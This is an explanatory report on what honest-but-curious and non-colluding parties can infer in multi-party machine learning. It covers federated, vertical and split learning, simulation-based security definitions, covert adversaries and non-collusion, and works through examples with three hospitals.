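# Honest-but-curious and non-colluding parties in multi-party machine learning, and what each can infer

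## The parties, what they exchange and what they might want to know

In multi-party machine learning, several organisations or devices train or run one model together while each keeps its own data. Common examples are hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient files, and phones whose owners' typing could improve a keyboard. Privacy claims for such systems usually rest on two assumptions. The first is that every party follows the agreed protocol, though it may keep and study whatever it sees. Cryptographers call such a party honest-but-curious, semi-honest or passive. The second is that certain parties do not collude, meaning they do not pool what they have seen. In this report, a "party" is an organisation, or a device together with its owner, and "the server wants" is shorthand for what the people who run the server want.

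The total number of patients with a condition may be large, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, but their records are scattered across many health systems and hard to combine. Seven hospitals across Europe are now testing DataTools4Heart, a platform for heart disease, on real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* (September 2026). The running example here is a smaller, invented version. Three hospitals, A, B and C, want a model that predicts which heart patients will return as emergencies within a month of discharge. A has 6,000 past patients, B has 3,000 and C has 1,000. A research institute with no patients of its own runs a server that coordinates the work.

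### One training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. The hospitals' model takes a patient's features (age, blood pressure, laboratory values) and returns a probability. For past patients each hospital also knows the right answer, the label: the patient came back or did not. The loss is a number that measures how far the prediction lies from the label, averaged over some batch of records. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves every weight a small way in the opposite direction, again and again:

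$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\nabla \ell(w)$ for the gradient of the loss on the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient entry for a weight is the prediction error times the value of that weight's feature.

A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear function after each. In the forward pass of a training step, the data enter at the bottom, each layer passes its outputs (its activations) to the next, and the top layer produces a prediction. The backward pass starts from the loss and works down, layer by layer, to find the gradient for every weight. Designers can therefore split the network between parties at a layer boundary. The party holding the lower layers needs only the gradient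 of the loss with respect to the activations at that boundary, which the party holding the upper layers sends, and can then compute the gradients for its own weights alone.

### Horizontal federated learning

In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold different records with the same features, as the three hospitals do. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016), introduced the method and the term "federated learning", with phones as the intended participants. In each round of training, the server sends the current model to some or all of the participants. Each of them computes an update on its own records and sends back only that update. The server then combines the updates into a new model for the next round.

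The simplest version, FedSGD, has each participant $k$ send the gradient $g_k$ computed on all its records. The server then takes one step, giving each participant a weight in proportion to its number of records $n_k$ out of the total $n$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Suppose the model has a single weight, now at 2.0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the hospitals' gradients are 1, 2 and −4. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.8, so the new weight is 1.92. The hospitals could instead take the step themselves, getting 1.9, 1.8 and 2.4, and the server could average those results in the same proportions, which also gives 1.92.

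In the second way of doing the sum, each hospital moves the weights itself, so it can take many steps before it reports. This is FedAvg. With five passes over its data in batches of 50, hospital A takes 600 steps in a round and hospital C takes 100, and the server receives only each hospital's final weights. McMahan and colleagues did this to reduce communication, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The word "update" covers both versions, since a server that knows the starting weights can subtract them from the final weights to get the change.

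Phones and hospitals differ in how much of this they see. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) distinguishes cross-device learning, which involves many phones or sensors, from cross-silo learning, which involves a few organisations such as hospitals or businesses. A phone joins a few rounds, when it is charging on a wireless network, while a hospital normally takes part throughout. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a participant can inspect every message from the server in the rounds it joins, including the current model. Hospital B therefore has the model from every stage of its training, and a phone has a few snapshots.

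### Vertical federated learning

Sometimes the parties know different things about the same people. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, take an insurer that wants to predict underwriting risk, with help from a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre. The insurer is the label party: it defines the task and holds the labels, and may have few features or none. The other two are feature parties. (The literature often says "active" and "passive" party for these roles. That use of "passive" has nothing to do with its use as a synonym for honest-but-curious.)

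The parties first establish which people they have in common, usually with private set intersection, a protocol for finding the overlap between two lists without exchanging the lists. Then, for each training step:

1. The label party picks a batch of people and sends their IDs to the feature parties.
2. Each feature party looks up those people, runs their data through its own lower part of the network, and sends back the result, a list of numbers per person known as an embedding.
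3. The label party joins the embeddings together, runs them through the upper part, compares the prediction with the label and updates the upper part.
4. It returns to each feature party the gradient with respect to that party's embeddings, and the feature party updates its lower part.

No party has the whole model at the end, so every new prediction needs all of them, and they must keep exchanging IDs and embeddings for as long as the insurer uses the model. In the three-hospital case the messages stop when training does, because every hospital has a full copy. The insurer knows the task but never sees the wearables firm's raw data, while the wearables firm need not be told what the model predicts, or even how many classes there are. Zhao and colleagues, who study sabotage of such models, found that most published attacks assume, without saying so, that the party supplying the features has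 this kind of knowledge. Any claimed inference may therefore depend on what the curious party already knew.

### Split learning

Split learning divides a network in two for a different reason, to spare the data holder most of the computing. In the basic form, which *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes, a radiology centre runs its images through the first few layers, up to the "cut layer", and sends the activations there to a server. The server finishes the forward pass, backpropagates to the cut layer, and returns only the gradient at that point. For 100 clients training an image classifier, the paper gives each client's share of the computing as about 0.15 teraflops, against 29.4 for federated learning.

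In this basic form, the client also sends the labels to the server, which needs them to compute the loss. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) states this explicitly, but it is easy to miss when a system is described with the phrase "no raw data leaves the hospital". If the label is a diagnosis, it may be the most sensitive item in the file. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore offer a U-shaped variant, in which the client keeps both the first and last layers and the server runs the middle ones. The server sends its outputs back to the client, which finishes the prediction, compares it with the label locally, and sends the server only a gradient from which to continue backpropagation.

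### Training on secret shares

In the fourth arrangement, the data leave the hospitals in a form that no single recipient can read. A secret share is one of several random-looking pieces that reveal a value only to someone who has enough of them. In *SecureML*, Mohassel and Zhang have every data owner split each number into two shares and send one to each of two servers. The owners can then go offline. The servers do all the training on shares. They add without communicating, but to multiply they exchange values masked with random numbers. At the end, they either combine their shares of the weights and output the model, or keep the weights in shares. This works whether the owners hold data on different patients or different features of the same patients. The servers may be outside firms or two of the data owners.

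Adding a third server makes the computation more efficient. In *SecureNN* (Wagh, Gupta and Chandran, 2019), two servers hold the shares and a third takes part in the computation without holding shares of its inputs or outputs. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Magara, Havemann and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to look for rare disease-related cells in patient samples, using a similar arrangement of two "proxies" and a helper that supplies random numbers. Twenty passes over one small dataset took about 1,200 seconds on a fast local network. Some designs combine arrangements, as in *Split Happens* (2025), where a client runs the first layers itself and passes the middle of a U-shaped network to two servers as shares.

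| Arrangement | Party | Messages it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal federated learning | Server | Every participant's update, each round |
| | Participant | The current model, in each round it joins |
| Vertical federated learning | Label party | Every feature party's embeddings, person by person |
| | Feature party | IDs of the people in each batch; gradients for its own embeddings |
| Split learning, basic | Server | Cut-layer activations and labels |
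| | Client | Gradients at the cut layer |
| Split learning, U-shaped | Server | Cut-layer activations; gradients from the client's last layers |
| | Client | Outputs of the server's layers; gradients at the cut layer |
| Secret-shared training | Each share-holding server | One share of everything; masked values from the other servers |
| | Data owner | The final output, if the servers release it to that owner |

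### What a curious party may be after

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, keeps a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that defines most of the targets below. The catalogue mainly covers attacks by an outsider with access to a finished model. A party to the training has an advantage over this outsider because it also has the messages in the table.

- A record: one patient's scan or file, recovered whole or nearly so. NIST calls this data reconstruction; when the starting point is an update, the usual name is gradient inversion.
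- A feature: a single sensitive value, such as a test result, for a person about whom the party already knows something else. In vertical learning it can be any column that another party holds.
- A label: in the running case, whether a given patient came back.
- Membership: whether a given person's record was in the training data at all. If every patient in the data has the same rare disease, the answer is a diagnosis.
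- A property of a whole dataset, such as the fraction of hospital C's patients who belong to some demographic group. This may expose no individual, and still be something that C would rather its competitors did not know.

Any party can be curious. Research on reconstructing data from gradients has mostly treated the server as the curious party, but *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) attempts to analyse participants who try the same thing. For vertical learning, *FedAdOb* (2024) considers a label party that wants the others' features and a feature party that wants the labels, both of which carry out the training faithfully.

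### The two assumptions at the three hospitals

Under the honest-but-curious assumption, the institute that runs the server sends all three hospitals the same agreed model, averages their updates in the agreed proportions, and does not change the loss or the hospitals' software. It may also store every update and spend years analysing them. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) defines the assumption in the same way and describes it as the one underlying most deployed federated systems. The assumption also applies to the hospitals, so Hospital B trains on its real records and returns a true update, but may keep every model it receives. A server that sent Hospital A a different model from the one it sent B, in order to learn from the difference in their updates, would break the assumption and count as malicious, the term for a party that may deviate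 from the protocol in any way.

The first assumption limits what a party does, while the second, non-collusion, limits whose views anyone can combine. A party's view is everything it sees in a run: its own data, its random numbers and the messages it receives. Suppose the hospitals choose secret shares, with the institute running one server and a hosting company the other. Both servers follow the protocol exactly, and each holds numbers that look like noise. If an employee of the hosting company copies its shares to someone at the institute, that person can add the two files together and recover 10,000 patient records. Non-collusion is not enough on its own either, since the server with two versions of the model needed nobody's help.

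A non-collusion assumption must specify which parties do not collude. Mohassel and Zhang assume an attacker may control any number of data owners and one of the two servers, so A, B and one server together should learn nothing about C's patients beyond what the trained model reveals. Their faster variant also requires the hospitals to assume that no server colludes with a data owner. Magara and colleagues allow for one corrupt party among their three and no collusion. *FastSecAgg* (2020), a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, tolerates a server that colludes with up to $T$ participants and reads everything they hold, sent or received. If the hospitals ran such a protocol with $T$ set to 1, C's update would be safe from the server and A working together, but C would have no guarantee if B joined them.

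## What it means to follow the protocol and still be curious

Calling a hospital honest-but-curious describes how it behaves but doesn't specify what it can learn. To determine that, cryptographers imagine that the parties hand the whole computation to an outsider everyone trusts, then ask whether taking part in the real protocol gives any party information that the outsider would not have given them.

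The test of security is whether an attacker needed the messages to learn something about a secret. Requiring that a curious party "learn nothing" is not enough, because an attacker may already know something about the secret, for instance that an encrypted message is in English. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) points out that this prior knowledge doesn't affect whether the encryption is any good. Security could also be defined by listing what must not happen, such as A learning C's figures or B copying A's input, but *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) rejects this method because nobody can tell when the list is complete.

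### A sum of three numbers

Suppose the hospitals want to know the total number of heart patients who came back to them last week, but each would rather keep its own figure private. A has 3, B has 5 and C has 9. If they had a trusted outsider, each hospital could privately give its number to the outsider, who would tell all three the total, 17. This imaginary arrangement is called the ideal functionality, and it defines what each party is supposed to get.

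Since no such outsider exists, the hospitals use secret shares. They do all arithmetic modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits.

1. Each hospital splits its number into three shares. It draws two of them at random and chooses the remaining one so that all three add up to the number.
2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.
3. Each hospital adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the total.
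4. The three totals add up to the answer.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 41 | 27 | 35 | 3 |
| B's number | 62 | 18 | 25 | 5 |
| C's number | 70 | 54 | 85 | 9 |
| Announced total | 73 | 99 | 45 | 17 |

A's view of this run consists of its input (3), the random numbers it drew (27 and 35) and the messages it received (62 and 70, then 99 and 45). To show that these messages are harmless, one writes a simulator, an algorithm that is given only A's input and output (3 and 17) and must produce a view that looks like the real one.

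Such a simulator is easy to build here. It draws A's two random numbers and the two incoming shares at random, and works out A's total from them. It then draws B's total at random and sets C's total to whatever brings the answer to 17. A real run produces numbers with exactly the same distribution, because the incoming shares are random, B's total includes a random share from C that A never saw, and C's total is fixed by the other two totals and the answer. Nobody could tell a simulated view from a real one, so A could have made up the whole exchange alone, knowing only 3 and 17.

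A can subtract its own input, 3, from the sum, 17, and learn that B's and C's inputs add up to 14. The security definition permits this because it lets a party learn anything it can compute from its own input and output. If A and B pool their views, they can also subtract B's 5 and learn that C's input was 9. The protocol is still secure in the technical sense, because a simulator given only 3, 5 and 17 can fabricate their joint view. A and B could also have worked out C's input if a trusted outsider had computed the sum for them.

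If two hospitals add their numbers, 3 and 5, each can subtract its own number from the sum to learn the other's. A protocol in which they simply email each other the numbers therefore meets the definition of security. In a homework exercise for *CS 598DH Secure Computation*, Heath asks whether a two-party sum is insecure if Alice learns all of Bob's input. It is not, because she could have worked out his input from the sum.

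With three hospitals, emailing the raw numbers is not secure against a single curious hospital. A would see 5 and 9 separately, and a simulator given only A's number, 3, and the total, 17, cannot produce them, since 6 and 8 would give the same total. Yet the protocol is secure against any two hospitals together, because they can work out the third number from the total anyway. Another of Heath's exercises asks for a protocol with this defect. A proof therefore has to cover every possible set of curious parties, not only the largest ones.

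### The general definition

Evans and colleagues state the definition for any number of parties. Let $\pi$ be the protocol and $\mathcal F$ the ideal functionality. Party $i$ has input $x_i$, output $y_i$ and view $V_i$. Let $C$ be the set of "corrupted" parties, meaning those whose views the attacker can read. In the honest-but-curious setting the word implies no more than that somebody is studying their files. The number $\kappa$, usually 128 or 256, sets how hard the encryption is to break. Two distributions are then compared:

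$$\text{Real}_\pi(\kappa, C;\, x_1,\dots,x_n) = \{V_i : i \in C\},\ (y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

$$\text{Ideal}_{\mathcal F,\text{Sim}}(\kappa, C;\, x_1,\dots,x_n) = \text{Sim}\big(C, \{(x_i,y_i) : i \in C\}\big),\ (y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

In the first line, the parties run the protocol and obtain the outputs $y_i$. In the second, the trusted outsider supplies the outputs, and the simulator generates the corrupted parties' views from those parties' inputs and outputs. The protocol securely realises $\mathcal F$ if there is a simulator for which the two distributions are indistinguishable, for every set $C$ and for all inputs.

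Indistinguishable has an exact meaning too. For every efficient test $D$ that looks at a sample and answers 0 or 1,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{Real}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{Ideal}) = 1]\big| \le \nu(\kappa),$$

where $\nu$ is negligible: as $\kappa$ grows, it eventually falls below one over any polynomial in $\kappa$. The test may know every party's input, so an attacker who comes with outside knowledge gains nothing from it. In the sum of three numbers the difference is exactly zero, and no amount of computing power would help. Protocols that rely on encryption give the weaker guarantee, which holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

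The definition includes everybody's outputs in both lines for two reasons. The first is correctness, since if $C$ is empty, the definition just requires the protocol to produce the right answers. The second appears in an example by Katz and Thiruvengadam (2013), in *Introduction to Secure Computation*. The outsider is supposed to give party 1 a random bit and party 2 nothing. In the protocol, party 1 flips a coin, tells party 2 the result and outputs it. Party 2's view alone is just a random bit, which a simulator can fake with its own coin. But the real bit always matches party 1's output, while the simulator's coin matches it only half the time. Party 2 has learned a secret, which one can see only by looking at the view and outputs together.

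The definition is relative to $\mathcal F$, which the parties choose. In the earlier example, the hospitals sent the server gradients of 1, 2 and −4, with a weighted average of 0.8. If the agreed functionality gives the server only the average, plain federated learning fails the test, since no simulator can recover those three numbers from 0.8. If it gives the server every gradient, the same protocol passes, but the proof guarantees very little. "Secure against an honest-but-curious server" therefore means nothing until one knows what the server was supposed to receive. Papers on federated learning often use "honest-but-curious" only to describe the server's conduct, without claiming that a simulator exists.

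A simulation proof does not help if the agreed output is itself revealing, as a trained model can be. In *Advanced Crypto*, a course taught in March 2026, Block (2026) still lists working out what people can infer from the output as one of the main problems in deploying such protocols.

### What the model presumes

Because the parties follow the protocol, the proof assumes that they use their real inputs. Hospital B enters 5 because it had 5 returning patients. The output is then a fixed function of the true data, so the simulator can start from that output. The proof also assumes that the parties draw their random numbers honestly. Lindell warns that a party that deviates only by choosing its random numbers badly may be able to break a protocol completely, and that some natural protocols have this weakness.

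His worked example is oblivious transfer, a building block of many secure computations. The sender holds two bits. The receiver gets the one it chooses without learning the other, and the sender does not learn which one it chose. The sender first publishes a function that anyone can compute forwards but only the sender can reverse. The receiver sends back two values, one for each bit. For the bit it wants, it runs a random starting point through the function. For the other bit, it draws a value directly, so it does not know the starting point. The sender reverses both values and hides each bit under a mask derived from the corresponding starting point. The receiver knows only one starting point, so it can remove only the mask on the bit it wanted.

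The sender's privacy depends on the receiver drawing that second value as instructed. If the receiver instead produces both values from starting points, it can remove both masks and read both bits. The sender cannot detect this, because the two kinds of value look the same. So a protocol can have a complete proof in the semi-honest model and still give no protection against this small deviation.

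Some tasks become trivial when every party follows the protocol. If the hospitals need a fair coin toss, one of them can flip a coin and report the result. If a bidder has to commit to a bid without disclosing it, the bidder can write it down, keep it, and read it out later. Lindell lists both as examples. Computing a joint function of private inputs does not become trivial in the same way.

A party's view covers the whole run, so the proof holds even if nobody deletes anything. The view usually leaves out messages between other parties, which are assumed to be encrypted. In the sum above, A must not be able to read the 25 that B sends to C or the 54 that C sends to B, because with both A could work out B's 5.

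Lindell and Evans and colleagues all admit that this makes for a weak attacker. They give several reasons to study it anyway.

- Semi-honest protocols are often the first step towards stronger ones. Some general methods take a protocol that is secure against curious parties and add checks that force everyone to follow it.
- Some parties do more or less trust each other. Hospitals may be bound by contract, and an auditor can inspect the software they run. An auditor has a much harder time finding out whether an analyst at one of them spent an afternoon with the saved messages, so it makes sense to want a guarantee against precisely that. In Lindell's version, the parties want to be sure that no record of their input turns up elsewhere.
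- An honest party can be burgled. Evans and colleagues give the case of participants who are trusted to act honestly but cannot promise that nobody will ever break into their storage. If someone steals hospital C's complete logs two years later, the thief holds C's view, and the proof applies to the thief as it did to C.

A protocol can therefore be worth having on the last ground alone, even among parties with no curiosity whatever.

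### Security against cheats does not always cover the curious

A protocol that is safe against malicious parties is not always safe against curious ones, even though a malicious party can do everything a curious one can and more. Hazay and Lindell (2010) published *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* because few people seemed to know this.

The reason is that the malicious definition treats inputs differently. A cheating party can pretend to have any data, so it has no "real" input. Evans and colleagues explain that the simulator in the malicious model may therefore choose which input to give the trusted outsider on the cheating party's behalf. In the semi-honest model, the simulator cannot choose the input.

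An exercise by Heath illustrates this with a very small example. Suppose hospital A holds a bit $x$, which is 1 if a certain patient has a certain diagnosis, and hospital B holds a bit $y$, which is 1 if that patient is in B's drug trial. B should learn $x$ AND $y$, and A should learn nothing. In the protocol, A sends $x$ to B, and B computes $x$ AND $y$.

If the patient is not in the trial, then $y = 0$ and B's proper output is 0 whatever the diagnosis. But B has seen $x$ in A's message. A simulator given only $y = 0$ and the output 0 cannot determine whether that message should be 0 or 1, so the protocol is insecure against a curious B. It is secure against a malicious B because the simulator may then send the trusted outsider $y = 1$, receive $x$ AND 1, which equals $x$, and copy it into the fabricated view. A malicious B could learn the diagnosis from the trusted outsider in the same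 way, so the protocol gives it no new advantage.

Hazay and Lindell's repair is to let the semi-honest party change its input before the run begins. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call such a party "augmented semi-honest", and security against malicious parties does imply security against this kind. The repair doesn't protect A's patient, because a B that tells the truth about its trial still sees a diagnosis it should not see. Anyone choosing a protocol because it is secure against malicious parties should ask whether its designers also proved it secure in the plain semi-honest sense.

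### What honest parties learn about each other

The malicious definition has another gap: it limits what cheating parties learn, but not what honest parties learn. If hospital A cheats, the proof must show that A learns nothing improper, but it need not limit what hospital B learns about hospital C. In *MPC with Friends and Foes*, Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky find this hard to reconcile with what people want from such protocols. They remark that most of us would not give our bank password even to a friend, and that a party that is honest today may later come under an attacker's control.

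A protocol can reveal private inputs to honest parties by design and still meet the usual definition of security. Alon and colleagues cite a published two-round protocol for five or more parties that is secure against one malicious party. Once the honest parties have identified the malicious party, they may have to reveal their private inputs to other honest parties to finish the computation.

Malicious parties can also leak data to an honest one. Suppose seven hospitals use a protocol that tolerates two malicious parties, and each input is split so that any three shares reconstruct it. Two malicious hospitals together hold only two shares of each input, which reveal nothing about it. But if they send both shares to an honest hospital, it has three, counting its own, and can reconstruct every other hospital's data. The malicious hospitals may never learn that data themselves.

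Laud and Pankova, in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties*, argue that a cheating party might send honest parties data they should not have because receiving it harms them. They treat data as a toxic asset, because whoever has it must protect it. A hospital that finds a competitor's patient records on its disks has to remove them, which can mean scrubbing or destroying storage media. Alon and colleagues argue that telling honest parties to delete such data is not enough, because reliable deletion is often unrealistic. A cheater can also hide the extra information in messages it was supposed to send anyway, so the recipients do not know there is anything to delete.

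"Friends and foes" security also limits what honest parties can learn. A protocol has $(t, h^*)$-security if, for any attacker controlling up to $t$ parties and any separate group of up to $h^*$ honest parties, one simulator can reproduce the attacker's view and another can reproduce the group's view. The group's simulator starts from the group's inputs and outputs and what the attacker would know in the ideal world, because a real attacker could send its knowledge to the group. In a related approach, Laud and Pankova model each honest party as a separate, passive adversary.

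The extra protection has a price. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Alon and colleagues proved that $m$ parties can compute every function with this security, and with a guarantee that the honest parties always get their output, exactly when

$$2t + h^* < m.$$

For one cheat and one curious honest party, that means at least four parties, so the three hospitals are one too few. The proof shows that with three parties, A and B together will at some point in the run have a better chance of working out the answer than C and B together. A follows the protocol up to that point, then quits and sends B everything it has. B can now often find the answer when C cannot. With a trusted outsider this could not happen, because A could not spoil the computation for C without also spoiling it for B.

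Using an ordinary protocol that tolerates more malicious parties than necessary does not always avoid these problems. Alon and colleagues give examples of protocols that are fully secure against $t + 1$ malicious parties but in which $t$ malicious parties can still leak data to an honest one.

The gap exists only when some party deviates from the protocol. If all the parties follow it, the semi-honest definition already covers each of them, because $C$ can be any single party. Laud and Pankova accordingly found that ordinary security implies their stronger kind when attackers are passive, but not when attackers may quit or cheat.

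### Parties who cheat if they can get away with it

Real organisations may fit neither model. A company may be willing to bend the rules for an advantage but unwilling to be publicly exposed for it. Aumann and Lindell call such parties covert adversaries. A protocol protects against them with deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ if the honest parties catch cheating with probability at least $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the cheat would succeed. The bound is multiplied by the probability of success because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred cannot be caught in half of all runs, however good the detection.

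Aumann and Lindell give three versions of the definition, each stricter than the one before. The weakest lets the simulator fail now and then, as long as the honest parties notice often enough. A cheat can then tamper so that it is caught only if the other side's secret is 1, which makes its risk depend on data it should not know. In the middle version, a party must decide in advance whether to cheat. If it does, it tells the trusted outsider and receives everyone's inputs, and the outsider exposes it with probability $\varepsilon$. The strictest version gives the cheat those inputs only if it escapes detection.

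Their two-party protocol shows how detection can work. One party prepares the computation as a scrambled circuit, which the other can evaluate without being able to read it. To keep the first party honest, the second receives $\ell$ scrambled copies, has all but one opened for inspection, and uses the one that remains. A single doctored copy escapes with probability $1/\ell$. A further safeguard splits each input bit into $s$ random pieces, and together the two give

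$$\varepsilon = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1 - 2^{-s+1}\right).$$

With $\ell = s = 3$ this is ⅔ × ¾ = ½, and with both at 10 it is about 0.9. For $\varepsilon = ½$ the protocol is less efficient than the version for semi-honest parties by only a constant factor. When Aumann and Lindell wrote, very few efficient protocols existed for malicious parties, and this efficiency was their main argument for a model between semi-honest and malicious.

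The covert model also lies between the semi-honest and malicious models in strength. A protocol secure against malicious parties is secure against covert parties for every $\varepsilon$, and a protocol secure against covert parties is secure against augmented semi-honest parties if $\varepsilon$ is not negligible. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the strictest version of covert security becomes equivalent to malicious security.

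People can act on an accusation only if it is reliable, so the honest parties must agree on who cheated and must almost never accuse an innocent party. This is difficult because quitting halfway may count as cheating, and computers crash. Aumann and Lindell point out that a party can save its state to disk and resume after a crash. They also offer a stricter definition under which merely stopping is never an offence. Saving state suits a hospital with a server room, but for phones, which drop out whenever they lose their wireless connection, the stricter definition looks like the only usable one.

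Even then, the honest parties can detect only what shows up in the messages they receive. Two hospitals that run the protocol faithfully and compare their logs afterwards send only the messages the protocol prescribes, so no deterrence factor applies to them.

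## What non-collusion means and what it makes possible

The usual definition of security assumes that corrupted parties collude, since a single attacker sees everything they see. *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation*, by Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, calls this attacker "monolithic". A protocol's collusion threshold is the largest number of parties whose views the attacker can pool without learning the protected data. For example, if two servers each hold one share of a record, the threshold is one.

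An attacker who corrupts every party already has all the data, so the usual definition of security provides no guarantee in that case. In practice, different attackers could each break into a different party, without knowing of each other, until all are corrupted. Kamara and colleagues wanted a definition that would still provide a guarantee then. They were studying parties that hand most of their computing to a powerful cloud server with no data of its own, and they expected the cloud company to have little reason to collude with any of them.

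### One attacker for each party

Kamara and colleagues describe a non-colluding attacker as one that "avoids revealing any useful information to other parties", meaning information that helps those parties learn more about an honest party's input than the protocol prescribes. They make this exact by changing the usual definition in two ways.

Security models with non-colluding parties replace the single attacker with several independent ones. Each attacker corrupts one party, sees only that party's view and shares no memory with the others. The attackers cannot communicate before or after the run, so they exchange only the protocol's own messages. If they also follow the protocol, these messages contain only what it prescribes, so independent honest-but-curious attackers are non-colluding.

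The second change is to check security one view at a time, which they call partial emulation. Let $H$ be the set of honest parties, and let $x_i$, $y_i$ and $V_i$ be party $i$'s input, output and view, as before. For each attacker $i$, the definition compares

$$\text{Real}^{(i)} = V_i,\ \{y_j : j \in H\} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \text{Ideal}^{(i)} = \text{Sim}_i(x_i, y_i),\ \{y_j : j \in H\}.$$

The protocol is secure if the two are indistinguishable for every $i$.

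The second change is necessary because of the first. Suppose one server sends another a random number, which then appears in both views. Two independent simulators would each make up their own number, and the two would rarely match. Anyone who compared the simulated views would notice the mismatch, but non-colluding parties never compare their views.

Even if every party is corrupted, so that $H$ is empty, the comparison still guarantees that each attacker learns nothing beyond its own party's input and output. For example, if two attackers each broke into one of the two servers that hold the hospitals' shares, neither would learn anything about the patients unless they communicated. The full definition also allows one attacker to control a coalition while each remaining corrupted party has its own attacker. Without any independent attackers, it reduces to the usual definition.

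Checking each party's view separately could miss some leaks. In Katz and Thiruvengadam's coin example, party 2 learned party 1's secret bit, and only a comparison with party 1's output exposed this. If each party has its own attacker, party 1 is no longer honest, so its output is no longer included in the comparison. Kamara and colleagues avoid the problem by defining security only for functions without randomness. The inputs then determine every output, and changing another party's secret reveals whether a view depends on it.

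### Parties that deviate

Independence is not enough to prevent collusion between parties that break the rules, because they can hide secrets in ordinary protocol messages. Other researchers have tried to block this channel with ballot boxes or a trusted mediator who relays the messages. Kamara and colleagues instead aim to describe parties that could collude this way but don't want to.

One party is non-cooperative towards another if a simulator that knows only the second party's output, and whatever outside knowledge it started with, can reproduce the messages between them. A party is isolated if a simulator with the same limited knowledge can reproduce its entire view. A party is isolated whenever all the others are non-cooperative towards it. The proof replaces the real messages with simulated ones, one sender at a time, and shows that nobody could detect any single replacement.

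A definition of non-collusion must not assume the security that the protocol is supposed to provide. If it required that the other parties never reveal anything useful, whatever the isolated party does to them, any protocol would be secure by assumption. Kamara and colleagues therefore require non-cooperation only towards an isolated party that follows the protocol. The others will not volunteer their secrets, but a dishonest party may still trick them into disclosing some, and the protocol must prevent this.

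A designer can also remove the channel between the servers. In *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026), two cloud servers evaluate a decision tree for a client without exchanging any messages. Li and Zhang chose this design to save time on slow networks, but it also leaves a cheating server no legitimate message in which to hide something for the other. The protocol withstands one malicious server, and Li and Zhang leave protection against two colluding servers to future work.

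### Multiplying on two servers

Suppose hospital A holds the number $x = 7$ and hospital B holds $y = 5$, and they want two servers to compute the product without learning either number. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping the remainder after division by 11. Each server gets one share of each number.

The servers can add shares on their own, but to multiply they need a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, all held as shares. Here $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 6$, and neither server knows any of the three.

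| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| $y$ | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| $a$ | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| $b$ | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| $c$ | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| $d = x - a$, opened | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| $e = y - b$, opened | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Product | 4 | 9 | 2 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $x$, and its share of $b$ from its share of $y$.
2. The servers send each other the results, so both now know $d = 7 - 2 = 5$ and $e = 5 - 3 = 2$.
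3. Since $x = d + a$ and $y = e + b$, the product is

$$xy = de + d\,b + e\,a + c = 10 + 15 + 4 + 6 = 35,$$

which is 2 modulo 11. The numbers $d$ and $e$ are public, so each server can work out its share of the last three terms alone. Server 1 also adds $de$. It gets 10 + 50 + 12 + 9 = 81, which is 4, and server 2 gets 20 + 14 + 8 = 42, which is 9.

Server 1 has seen its own shares and two incoming numbers, 1 and 10. It knows that $x - a = 5$. If $x$ were 8, $a$ would be 3; if $x$ were 0, $a$ would be 6. To server 1, every value of $a$ is equally likely, so every value of $x$ remains possible. A simulator could have drawn all of these numbers at random. The same is true for server 2.

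Each multiplication needs a fresh triple, as *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022) points out. If the servers used $a = 2$ again to hide the number 9, they would open 7, and by comparing it with the earlier 5 they would learn that the second secret is 2 larger than the first. A mask can be reused for the same value, however, because the servers learn nothing new from opening the same masked value twice. Training goes through the same records many times, and Mohassel and Zhang hide each record under the same mask every time.

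The party that supplies the triple knows that $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. It never sees the 5 and the 2 that the servers open, so alone it learns nothing about the secrets. If it colludes with either server, it can add 5 + 2 and 2 + 3 to recover both. A two-server design with an outside supplier therefore depends on three parties not colluding. *VERTICES* (2023), a system for two parties that hold different features of the same people, uses such a supplier because the alternatives are slow.

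Mohassel and Zhang's faster variant forbids collusion between servers and data owners because the data owners supply the triples. A hospital that colludes with a server can unmask the model's weights during training and may learn something about the other hospitals' patients from them.

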